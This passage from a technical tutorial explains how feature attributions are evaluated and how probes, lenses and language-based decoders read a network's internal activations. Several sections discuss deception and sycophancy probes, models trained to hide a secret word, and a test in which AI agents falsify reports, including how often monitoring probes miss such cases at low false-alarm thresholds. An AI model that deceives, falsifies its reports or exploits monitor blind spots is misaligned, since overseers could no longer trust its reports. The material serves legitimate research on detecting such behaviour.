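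Knowing more about the model can also help. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2025) considers a user who knows the model's function class and its output for one input. It calls an explanation informative if it rules out at least one previously possible pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. Common explanations fail to meet even this low bar when the function class is too broad.

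| Explanation | Not informative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions | Functions whose gradients are bounded and cannot change too fast |
| Interventional SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |
| An example with the opposite outcome | Decision trees of any depth | Decision trees of limited depth |

SHAP fails for deep trees because an applicant's scores depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with hers. A deep enough tree can produce any outputs for a finite number of other inputs without changing her scores. Günther and colleagues prove that this holds even for sums of one-feature trees, where SHAP recovers each feature's own contribution exactly.

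Their positive results have limited practical use. A sum of 1,000 trees of depth 6, a realistic credit model, can be rewritten as one tree of depth up to 6,000. Because this depth is bounded, SHAP is informative in their sense, but the proof relies on samples of more than 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ inputs. Their advice to supplement an explanation with extra facts is more useful. For example, a gradient becomes informative if the user also knows that it is stable near the input.

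### Starting from other axioms

One response to these limits of complete and linear methods is to choose different axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They start with the simplest possible models, which output 1 inside a box and 0 outside it. Suppose there are two features, each between 0 and 1, and the box has width w₁ along the first and w₂ along the second. The first feature gets a score of w₂ if its value falls within the box's range, and 0 otherwise. They use w₂ because when the box covers almost the whole range of the second feature, the output depends mostly on the first.

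Any continuous model is approximately a sum of many small boxes, each multiplied by the model's output there. Adding up their scores gives

score of feature 1 = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy

which is the average output when the first feature keeps its actual value and the second takes every value from 0 to 1. Statisticians already knew this quantity as partial dependence. Other starting scores for the boxes lead to other existing methods.

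If all three fields are treated as numbers between 0 and 1, the refused loan applicant's scores are (1, 1, 3/4). The unused postcode gets 3/4, the model's average output, because the framework no longer requires unused features to get zero. Subtracting that average from each score gives (1/4, 1/4, 0), which is more sensible but restores part of what the framework had dropped.

The new axioms don't remove the ambiguity about slopes either. With a single feature, partial dependence is just the output, so x² − x and the second model above both score 0 at x = 1. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist instead of better axioms. It would make researchers report the assumptions behind their scores, such as the baseline and the path.

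Taimeskhanov and Garreau's framework makes it easier to match a score to a question. They show that any linear attribution that varies continuously with the model is a weighted sum, or integral, of the model's outputs, with weights that can be positive or negative. The weights show which inputs a score depends on. Partial dependence puts all its weight on inputs where the feature has its actual value, so it cannot show what would happen if that value changed. To find out whether raising a feature by δ raises the output, one can weight the output after the change by 1 and the output before it by −1. This score takes two runs of the model and is the same as querying the model directly.

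## Testing attributions against the model

The impossibility theorems describe what can go wrong for some model in a large class, so they don't show how well a method works on the models people actually train. Nobody knows the right attributions for these models, except those with planted rules. Researchers therefore check attributions indirectly by deleting the highest-scoring inputs, scrambling the model, comparing methods with one another, or testing whether the scores help people understand the model.

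### Deletion tests

If an attribution is faithful, deleting the top-scoring input features should change the output a lot, and keeping only those features should change it little. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned this idea into two measures for text classifiers. Let r be the set of input features that an explanation selects, and f the model's probability for its original prediction. Then

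comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without r)

sufficiency = f(x) − f(r alone)

A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, confusingly, low sufficiency, as *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) spells out. For the refused loan applicant, with zero in place of a deleted field, the values are:

| Fields given as reasons | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
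|---|---|---|
| Missed payment and low income | 1 | 0 |
| Missed payment only | 0 | 0 |
| Postcode only | 0 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 0 |

The correct explanation gets the best possible values, but so does one that lists the whole form, including the unused postcode. A fair comparison therefore needs explanations of equal length. Even then, comprehensiveness gives an explanation that lists only the missed payment the same value as one that lists only the postcode.

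Different measures can also contradict each other. One popular alternative is the fraction of features one must delete, in order of rank, before the decision flips. The more lenient lender refuses only applicants with both problems. Deleting the missed payment flips that refusal at once, so an explanation that ranks it first gets the best possible flip score. But a missed payment alone would not lead to a refusal, so an explanation that names only that field has the worst possible sufficiency, 1. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that explanations with the best flip scores can have the worst sufficiency.

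The results also depend on what replaces the deleted features. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, note the criticism that methods score better on a deletion test if they internally use the same replacement value as the test.

### Damaged inputs and retraining

A deletion can lower the score just by producing an input unlike the model's training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their image classifier was 76.7 percent accurate on ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90 percent of each image's pixels with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5 percent. They then trained a new network on images with the same kind of damage, and it reached 63.5 percent. Most of the information needed for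 the task had survived, so most of the original drop occurred because the first network hadn't been trained on such images. A deletion test without retraining would have made the randomly chosen pixels look extremely important.

Their benchmark, ROAR (remove and retrain), therefore retrains every time:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace the top-scoring 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of pixels in each image with the average colour.
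3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images, and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Compare the result with that of a random ranking. A lower accuracy means a better method.

Hooker and colleagues ran this test on three image collections, training five networks for each setting. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking at every level of deletion. SmoothGrad didn't help, and made gradients and Integrated Gradients worse. Two variants of it, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, did far better than random. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores from the noisy copies before averaging them, and VarGrad takes their variance.

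These results are less damaging than they look, because the attributions explain the original network, not the retrained one. Suppose again that the postcode always matches the missed payment, and that missed payments and low incomes are independent coin flips. If we delete the missed payment and retrain, the new model can still predict every decision from the postcode and income. If we delete low income instead, the new model can be at most 75 percent accurate. ROAR would therefore rate low income as more important, although the lender's formula treats the two fields identically.

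Hooker and colleagues' own demonstration has a similar problem. They generated 16 features as

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10

where the label depends on whether z is positive, a is zero for all but four features, and η and ε are noise. They then deleted the other 12 features first, which they considered the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it held up until the four informative features began to go. They took this as evidence that a test without retraining is misleading. But the linear model does use the other 12 features. The noise η affects all 16, and the fitted model gives the 12 nonzero weights in order to subtract it. Deleting them hurt the model because it relied on them. ROAR correctly found that they say nothing about the label on their own, which is a different matter.

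The benchmark also favours blurred attribution maps. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, blurred maps before running the benchmark. Blurring uses neither the model nor the image, so it cannot add information about the model, yet it improved the score in 76 of 81 comparisons. Taking the maximum over neighbouring pixels improved it in 74. ROAD, a variant of ROAR that removes pixels differently, gave similar results. These results alone don't prove that the higher scores are wrong, since blurring could average out noise and bring a ranking closer to the right one.

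Their comparison of random deletions, which don't depend on any model, is more convincing. On photographs of birds, deleting a random 90 percent of pixels left a retrained network with 62.0 percent accuracy, but deleting one random rectangle of the same size left it with 5.3 percent. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad tend to remove whole objects, while the other methods remove scattered pixels, so some of these two methods' large lead may come from the shape of what they delete.

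### Controlling how much text remains

Retraining a large language model for every method under test is impractical. Instead, some researchers soften the deletion. They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and keep each word i with a probability equal to its score sᵢ. Let Δ be the distance between the model's next-token probabilities for the original text and those for the altered text, and let Δ₀ be the distance when every word is blank. Then

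soft sufficiency = max(0, Δ₀ − Δ) / Δ₀

Soft comprehensiveness is Δ/Δ₀ when each word instead disappears with probability sᵢ. Higher is better for both.

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that a method can do better on soft sufficiency just by giving higher scores, because the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. On film reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average, whereas Integrated Gradients kept 18. Random scores had a soft sufficiency of 0.132, against 0.089 for Integrated Gradients, and beat all six established methods tested.

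Their solution is to replace each score sᵢ with sᵢ^α, and to choose α separately for each method and text so that the average equals a fixed number π:

(1/m) Σᵢ sᵢ^α = π

where m is the number of words. Every method then keeps the same expected share of the text. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

Suppose the loan file has one sentence each about the missed payment, the low income and the postcode. Method P scores them 0.81, 0.81 and 0.09, and method Q scores them 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3. Both methods rank the sentences the same way, but Q keeps 2.1 sentences on average and P only 1.71, so at least one ground for refusal remains 99 percent of the time with Q and 96 percent with P. Setting π = 0.7 gives α = 1/2 for P and α = 1 for Q, which makes their scores identical and removes Q's advantage.

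With this control, random scores had the lowest average sufficiency on both models tested. But on comprehensiveness, random scores beat three of the seven established methods on one model and two on the other. Most methods beat random scores only when π was above about one half. Huang and Chan aren't sure whether this is because the models need context to do the task or because the methods put the top words in the wrong order.

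The paper's own attribution method, Grad-ELLM, had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but this is weak evidence that it is better. On one model it led DeepLIFT by only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other, three methods score higher than Grad-ELLM if one of the five datasets, a set of yes/no questions, is left out.

### Scrambling the model

If a method's maps stay the same when the model changes, they cannot explain the model. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the parameter test, they replaced the weights of a trained image network with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, until no learned weights remained. In the label test, they trained a network on shuffled labels, which it could only memorise, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

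Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map. In the parameter test, the maps from these two failing methods barely changed even when the whole network was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines in a picture without using any model.

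With Integrated Gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird in a photograph remained visible after several groups of layers had been randomized. But the signs of the scores changed so much that their rank correlation with the original scores fell to zero almost immediately. (Rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.) With a black baseline, both methods give a black pixel a score of zero in any network, so the outline of a bright object stays visible. A developer who looked only at the picture could easily mistake the map of a random network for a real explanation.

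Later work questioned the tests themselves. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) found that guided backpropagation and relevance propagation clearly beat several gradient methods on deletion tests, despite doing worse on the parameter test. Five of the six researchers had helped invent relevance propagation, so they had a stake in the result, but their two explanations for the conflicting results are sound.

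One is that noise does well on the parameter test. A common way to compare two maps, A and B, is the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps within a small patch, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance near zero, so their similarity is very low and they pass easily. Gradient maps are noisy, which could account for some of their success.

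The other objection concerns networks that are only partly random. The network can be written as g(φ(x)), where φ stands for the lower layers and g for the upper ones. If φ's output doesn't depend on a patch of lake, the network's output can't either, whatever g is. A faithful map should therefore leave that patch blank both before and after g is randomised, but the test counts this similarity against the method. The objection doesn't apply to guided backpropagation, whose maps stayed the same even when φ was random too.

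Whether a method passes also depends on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) built images containing two objects and trained networks to predict a label that depended on only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object that mattered, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so both it and plain gradients passed. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that results also depend on how the random weights are drawn.

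The parameter test still gives good reason not to debug a network with a method whose maps don't depend on the network's weights. But it is a poor way to rank the methods that pass, because pure noise would rank first.

### When methods disagree

Comparing methods with one another requires no deletions and no retraining. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. Most of them cared about which features came out on top, in what order and with what sign, and not about the exact scores. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest is

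feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k

Stricter versions count a shared feature only if it also has the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare the order of all features, or of a chosen set.

They applied LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad to models of four kinds of data:

| Data | Finding |
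|---|---|
| COMPAS, 7 facts about each criminal defendant | 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations for multiple defendants |
| German Credit, 20 facts about each loan applicant | Generally stronger disagreement than on COMPAS |
| News sentences, with words as features | In most pairs, under 10 percent of the top 11 words had the same rank |
| Photographs | Rank correlation of 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad |

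Some of these figures need careful interpretation. COMPAS has only seven features, and the study compared the top five, so two random rankings would share 71 percent of their top five on average. For the photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole patches, while the gradient methods scored single pixels.

Two methods can disagree without either being wrong. On the tabular data, plain gradients agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but there was little agreement across the two pairs, as we would expect if the first pair measures sensitivity and the second assigns credit. For the refused loan applicant, the gradient is (0, 0, 0) and Integrated Gradients gives (1/2, 1/2, 0). Both are correct because they measure different things. Agreement doesn't show that two methods are right, either, because they may share errors. LIME and KernelSHAP are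 likely to, since both fit a linear formula to the effects of deletions. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods agree more, but I would give little weight to the resulting agreement, because the training changes the model without testing the scores.

Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 people, about half from universities and half from companies, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, people chose KernelSHAP 67 percent of the time it appeared and gradient × input 7 percent. Their most common reasons were a method's theory or publication date (33 percent) and a better match with their intuition (32 percent). Fourteen participants said they encountered such disagreements in their own work, and only two of them proposed measuring which explanation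 was more faithful. People who choose by intuition favor plausible explanations, so they would tend to miss it when a model relies on something unexpected.

### Whether attributions help people

A faithful explanation can still be useless to the person reading it. To find out whether attributions help, researchers compare how people do on a task with and without the attribution scores. A good study also includes a placebo, because any chart might make people pay closer attention.

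Dinu, Bigham and Kolter (2020), in *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations*, ran such a study with 796 people recruited online. Each person saw ten pairs of models that predicted the price of Airbnb listings, with a bar chart of feature scores for each model, and had to pick the model that would be more accurate in the real world. One model had learned from listings in New York and the other from listings in Los Angeles, and the test listings were all from New York. The charts showed SHAP values, the coefficients of one of two simple linear models (ridge and lasso), or random numbers as a placebo. This table gives the percentage of correct choices:

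| Chart | 19 numeric features | With 8 further features, mostly categories | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 49.5 | 60.2 | 54.8 |
| Ridge coefficients | 55.1 | 46.7 | 50.9 |
| Lasso coefficients | 54.1 | 54.3 | 54.2 |
| SHAP | 52.6 | 69.5 | 61.6 |

SHAP helped, but less than a comparison with chance would suggest. With the larger set of features, people who saw SHAP values were right 19.5 percentage points more often than chance, but people who saw random numbers instead got more than half of that gain. Dinu and colleagues suggest, as a plausible explanation, that people relied on each model's error on the example, which the screen also showed. Always picking the model with the smaller error would have given 50 percent correct answers with the smaller set of features and 60 percent with the larger one, almost exactly the results with random numbers.

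Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 lay people to judge whether an image classifier's label was right. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, automatically accepting labels above a certain confidence was correct 80.8 percent of the time. People who saw the label and the classifier's confidence reached 84.8 percent, and those who also saw a heatmap reached up to 88.8 percent. But one of the three kinds of heatmap came from a separate program that finds the most prominent object in a picture and ignores the classifier. In a wider test that included images altered to fool the classifier, this heatmap did about as well as Grad-CAM and a deletion-based method, with no significant differences among the three. The heatmaps may therefore have helped mainly by directing people's attention to the object.

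The benefit disappeared when people checked dog breeds. The automatic rule was right 81.1 percent of the time, and people did worse with or without heatmaps. In the wider ImageNet test, people who saw the three most similar training images with the predicted label were right 76.1 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent for Grad-CAM and 72.4 percent for confidence alone. These examples did not work better than heatmaps on dogs.

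The clearest benefit appeared when a model relied on something it should have ignored. Colin and colleagues recruited 1,150 people to learn to predict a classifier's decisions, and kept about 240 for each of three tasks after screening. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the classifier's decisions and, in most groups, attribution maps. They then predicted its decisions on seven new images without maps. A control group saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions in the last round:

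| Map | Husky or wolf | Two families of leaves | Two species of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Unrelated to the classifier | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Plain gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

The husky classifier relied on the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment. Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad significantly improved participants' predictions of the classifier's output. This is better evidence than the original experiment because Colin and colleagues tested whether people could predict the classifier, not just whether they trusted it, and because the unrelated maps did not help. On leaves, which few participants could have classified on their own, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and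 Integrated Gradients gave smaller but significant gains. No map helped with the two kinds of fox, which the classifier often confused.

Colin and colleagues suggest that the maps failed on foxes because they show which parts of an image influenced the classifier but not which properties of those parts mattered. A highlighted patch of snow is easy to interpret, but people can't tell from a highlighted ear whether its shape, size or colour mattered. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked alike.

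They also compared each method's usefulness with its score on a deletion test and found little relation, perhaps a slightly negative one. This is weak evidence that faithfulness and usefulness conflict, because the comparison covered six methods and maps helped on only two tasks. Still, a developer cannot use the deletion score to pick the most helpful method.

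## Reading internal representations with probes

An attribution map can highlight a fox's ear without showing which property of the ear mattered. Researchers can learn more by examining the activations, the numbers a network computes between input and output. A probe is a small classifier that predicts a chosen property, such as the shape of the ear, from those numbers alone. If the probe predicts the property accurately on images it wasn't trained on, the activations at that layer contain information about it.

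### How to train a probe

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. Researchers now usually apply it to a finished model:

1. Freeze the model, so that its weights no longer change.
2. Run it on many labelled inputs and record the activations h at one layer.
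3. Fit a linear classifier that predicts the label from h.
4. Measure its accuracy on inputs that played no part in the fitting.
5. Repeat for other layers.

With D possible labels, the probe is

p = softmax(Wh + v)

where softmax turns D scores into probabilities that sum to 1. Training adjusts only W and v. It minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p(correct label) over the training examples. For a yes/no property, the probe reduces to a single score s = w · h + v, and the loss on each example is log(1 + e^(−ys)), where y is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The weights w form a direction in the space of activations, and the score measures how far an input's activations lie along it.

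The probe sends no gradient back to the model, because that would change the model to make the property easier to read. A linear probe's loss has no local minima worse than the best solution, so a poor result is unlikely to come from training getting stuck. A more flexible probe might learn to compute the property itself, as Barez and colleagues warn, and its success would then reveal less about the model.

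A small network for the loan example shows what probes can find. It computes the refusal score a + b − ab as u₁ − u₂, where u₁ = ReLU(a + b) and u₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1) are internal units.

| Missed payment (a) | Low income (b) | u₁ | u₂ | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

A probe on the form can always detect whether the applicant missed a payment. A probe on u₁ and u₂ is right at most 75 percent of the time if all four rows are equally common, because the two middle rows have identical activations. The activations don't show which problem an applicant has if she has only one. However, a linear probe on u₁ and u₂ can pick out the applicants with exactly one problem, which no linear probe on a and b can do, because u₁ − 2u₂ equals 1 for them and 0 for everyone else.

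A layer can therefore lose information about the input and still make what remains more useful. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion. The file's raw bytes contain everything in the picture, but a person reading them could not quickly recognize the lion.

### Probes in image networks

Alain and Bengio fitted probes to ResNet-50, an image classifier with 16 blocks of layers and 1,000 categories. The probes' error rate was 99 percent at the input, 94 percent after the first block, 51 percent after the thirteenth and 31 percent after the last. The error rate fell at nearly every block, although training directly optimizes linear separability only at the end of the network.

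Part of this improvement comes from how they measured it. To keep the probes small, they reduced each channel of a layer to one number, so the probe at the input received three numbers per image and the probe at the last block received 2,048. But the error also fell where the number of channels stayed the same, from 77 to 51 percent over the six blocks with 1,024 channels.

In a small network for handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probes' error from 8 percent to 2 percent before the network was trained. High probe accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to represent something.

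Probes also revealed a fault that didn't show up in the training loss. Alain and Bengio built a network of 128 layers, far too deep to train normally, and added a connection that let the input skip the first half. The network then learned to classify digits, but probes showed that no useful signal was passing through the skipped layers, even though their weights weren't zero.

### Choosing a token and a layer

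A language model has separate activations for every token at every layer, so a probe could read a 1,000-token text at 32,000 places in a model with 32 layers. Information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the last tokens before the answer are a natural place to probe. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used the activations at these tokens to predict whether a model would solve a maths or coding problem before it had written anything.

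Researchers usually report such results as AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared several probe designs on Llama-3.1-8B. In each pair of deception examples, the assistant began to state the same fact, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive. The probe read only the tokens of the fact. If it had also read the instruction, it could have learned to recognise the word "deceptive".

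Which tokens a probe should read depends on where the evidence is. In one study's examples of sycophancy, or agreeing with a user's false claim, the replies differed mainly in the final word, so a probe on the last token did best, with an AUROC of 0.88 on a new subject, mathematics. Signs that a conversation had high stakes were spread over the whole text, so averaging the scores of all tokens gave a higher AUROC (0.77) than using the last token alone (0.69).

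The best layer also varied, from 12 of 32 for deception to 19 for sycophancy and 20 for high stakes. Bajwa and Poesio suggest that more complex properties emerge in later layers. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that the truth of factual statements is readable in early layers but does not separate from negation until the middle layers, while the truth of arithmetic statements keeps getting clearer into the late layers. The deception and sabotage probes in *Telling FIBS* (2026) read six layers, between 30 and 90 percent of the way through the model, to avoid having to pick one.

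### Choosing a type of probe

The main alternative to fitting a linear classifier is to subtract one average from another:

w = μ⁺ − μ⁻

where μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the mean activations of the positive and negative examples. This requires no training, but can miss what a fitted probe finds. In the loan network, the applicants with exactly one problem have mean activations of (1, 0), and the others average (1, 1/2). The difference is (0, −1/2), which ignores u₁ and so cannot separate applicants with one problem from those with none. Logistic regression, the usual fitted probe, can find u₁ − 2u₂ and get all four rows right.

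Bajwa and Poesio found that logistic regression detected deception and high stakes on new data better than the difference of means did, but adding the difference of means to the activations had more effect on the model's own yes/no judgement of whether the property was present. The best direction for detecting a property is therefore not always the best one for intervening on the model.

Nonlinear probes don't always predict better than linear ones. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that their linear probes got worse at predicting whether a model would solve maths problems when the model reasoned for longer, with AUROC falling from 0.78 to 0.64. A small neural network used as the probe reached 0.76. On coding problems with the same long reasoning, however, the neural network scored 0.64, below the linear probe's 0.69.

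Attention probes learn which tokens to read. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, write the score as

s = Σₜ αₜ (θᵥ · hₜ), with α = softmax(θ_q · h₁, θ_q · h₂, …)

where hₜ are the activations at token t. One learned direction, θ_q, sets the weight of each token and the other, θᵥ, measures the property. Very long inputs make such probes expensive to train. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports an error rate of 2.38 percent for an attention probe trained on inputs of up to a million tokens, at 22 times the cost of training on short ones. A redesigned probe trained only on short inputs reached 2.53 percent.

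### Truth and deception probes

A truth probe predicts whether a statement is true from the activations of a model processing it. In the best-known examples, Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about cities and tested them on negated statements about Spanish translations. The probes were 96 percent accurate on a Llama-2 model with 13 billion parameters and 99 percent accurate on one with 70 billion. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares these results with those of a classifier given only the words, which did no better than guessing, so the probes were not just picking up phrasing. The training data included negated statements, which matters because, as *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) notes, probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones.

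Truth probes don't always need labels. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) describes how Burns and colleagues found a truth direction from the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

Deception is harder to label, since a false statement may be an honest mistake. For their honesty probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim therefore used only questions that the model had answered correctly before it was pressured to say something else. They also found that a probe trained on one to ten dishonest answers usually improves when its training data also includes hundreds of honest ones. This is useful because real cases of deception may be rare.

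*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examined eight earlier linear probes for truth, lies or deception, which differed mainly in their training data. A probe's training examples are therefore a better guide to what it detects than its name.

Deception probes can look nearly perfect on test sets but miss many cases when a monitor has to keep false alarms very rare. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999 on deception unlike their training examples, according to *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsified reports by AI agents had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 57 percent of the cases when the threshold was set to flag 2 percent of neutral turns, and only 19 percent when it was set to flag 1 percent. At the 2 percent setting, 10,000 neutral turns would produce about 200 false alarms. AUROC does not show this problem because it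 counts all pairs of examples equally, whereas false alarms come from the few innocent turns with the highest scores.

The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the activations came from another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processed the records of their work. The probe could therefore respond only to signs of falsification in those records, not to anything present only inside Gemini.

### The logit lens and its successors

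A probe can find only properties that someone thought to label. The logit lens, which a researcher writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. A language model's last step multiplies its final activations by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token. The logit lens applies this step early, to the activations h at an intermediate layer:

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is a list of the tokens that the model would favour if it stopped there.

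The logit lens assumes that intermediate layers represent information in the same way as the last one, which is reasonable for late layers but often wrong for earlier ones. According to *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), its readings favour certain tokens, are unreliable in early layers, and fail entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT. The tuned lens corrects for the differences between layers with a learned linear map for each layer, trained to match the model's final output. But this training can make the lens show the final answer at layers that represent intermediate steps. For a loan refusal, it might show "refuse" at a layer where the activations represent "missed payment".

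A newer method, the Jacobian lens, comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026). It uses gradients to measure how activations at one layer affect the final layer:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂hₜ, reading = softmax(W_U norm(Jh))

The average covers 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions in which t′ is t or later. If J were the identity matrix, this method would be the logit lens. Unlike a gradient map, which describes one output, the average describes what an activation tends to make the model output across many contexts.

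In one test, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 silently while copying an unrelated sentence. The lens showed "nine" at intermediate layers and "seven" at later ones, though neither word appeared in the output. The lens's readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and each is a single token, so concepts that need several tokens can be hard to recognise. The directions it uses account for at most 10 percent of the variation in activations. If a word is missing from the lens's list, the model may still hold the information in another form.

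### Descriptions in words

Other methods use a language model to write sentences describing activations. Barez and colleagues explain that Patchscopes inserts an activation into a prompt with instructions to repeat or describe it. Ordinary training doesn't prepare models for such input, so their output can leave out details.

An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations, such as whether the text is in French, using examples with known answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) reports that oracles often give vague or invented answers, and that the training changes it describes improved capability only marginally. An oracle can also reconstruct the nearby text and answer from that, so it is hard to tell whether its answer reflects anything beyond the input.

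An oracle's results also depend on how the question is asked. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) found that rephrasing the question could shift an oracle's scores by 10 percent. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) tested four oracles on models trained to conceal a secret word. The oracles were most accurate, and their confidence most informative, when they scored a list of candidate words instead of answering freely. An auditor can use this approach only if they can list the possible answers in advance.

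The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues need neither questions nor known answers. One model, the verbaliser, turns an activation h into a description z. A second, the reconstructor, sees only z and tries to rebuild h. Training minimises

‖h − reconstruction from z‖²

so a description earns a better reward if it helps the reconstructor more. Both models first learn from summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions readable. The trained versions recover 60 to 80 percent of the variation in activations.

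The descriptions have helped find faults. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. Russian appeared in the descriptions well before the reply, which suggested that the model had identified the user as a Russian speaker. The researchers then found training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

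Individual claims in the descriptions are much less reliable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed about the same throughout training. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. These checks cover only claims about the input, because nobody can check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

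Tests with secret words avoid the problem of copied text because the word is not in the prompt. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the word appeared in descriptions at 14 to 27 percent of positions. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) described how the altered model's activations differed from the original's, and recovered the word for most of the models tested. The method did not match the best alternatives on a harder task, detecting broad misbehaviour after narrow training.

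Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, object that a description can identify an activation without describing it correctly. In the loan example, suppose again that the postcode always matches the missed payment, and that the model's activations represent only the payment. The description "lives in the postcode" would let the reconstructor rebuild those activations perfectly, even though it names the wrong fact. A description can therefore score well on reconstruction without being faithful, so its claims need independent checks.

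### From a probe to an input

Suppose a language model reads a loan file and refuses the applicant. An analyst trains a probe on other files to detect missed payments, then applies it to every token and layer of this one. If the probe's score rises at the sentence about the missed payment, the model represents the fact there. If the score is also high at the last token before the decision, the information is present where the model produces its answer. If the score never rises, the sentence may have had no effect, but the model could also represent the fact in a way that a linear probe misses.

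A high probe score at one token doesn't show where the information came from, because attention moves information between tokens. But the score depends on the input, just as the model's output does, so an analyst can delete a sentence and see whether the score falls. This could show, for example, that a probe meant to detect missed payments was responding to the postcode.

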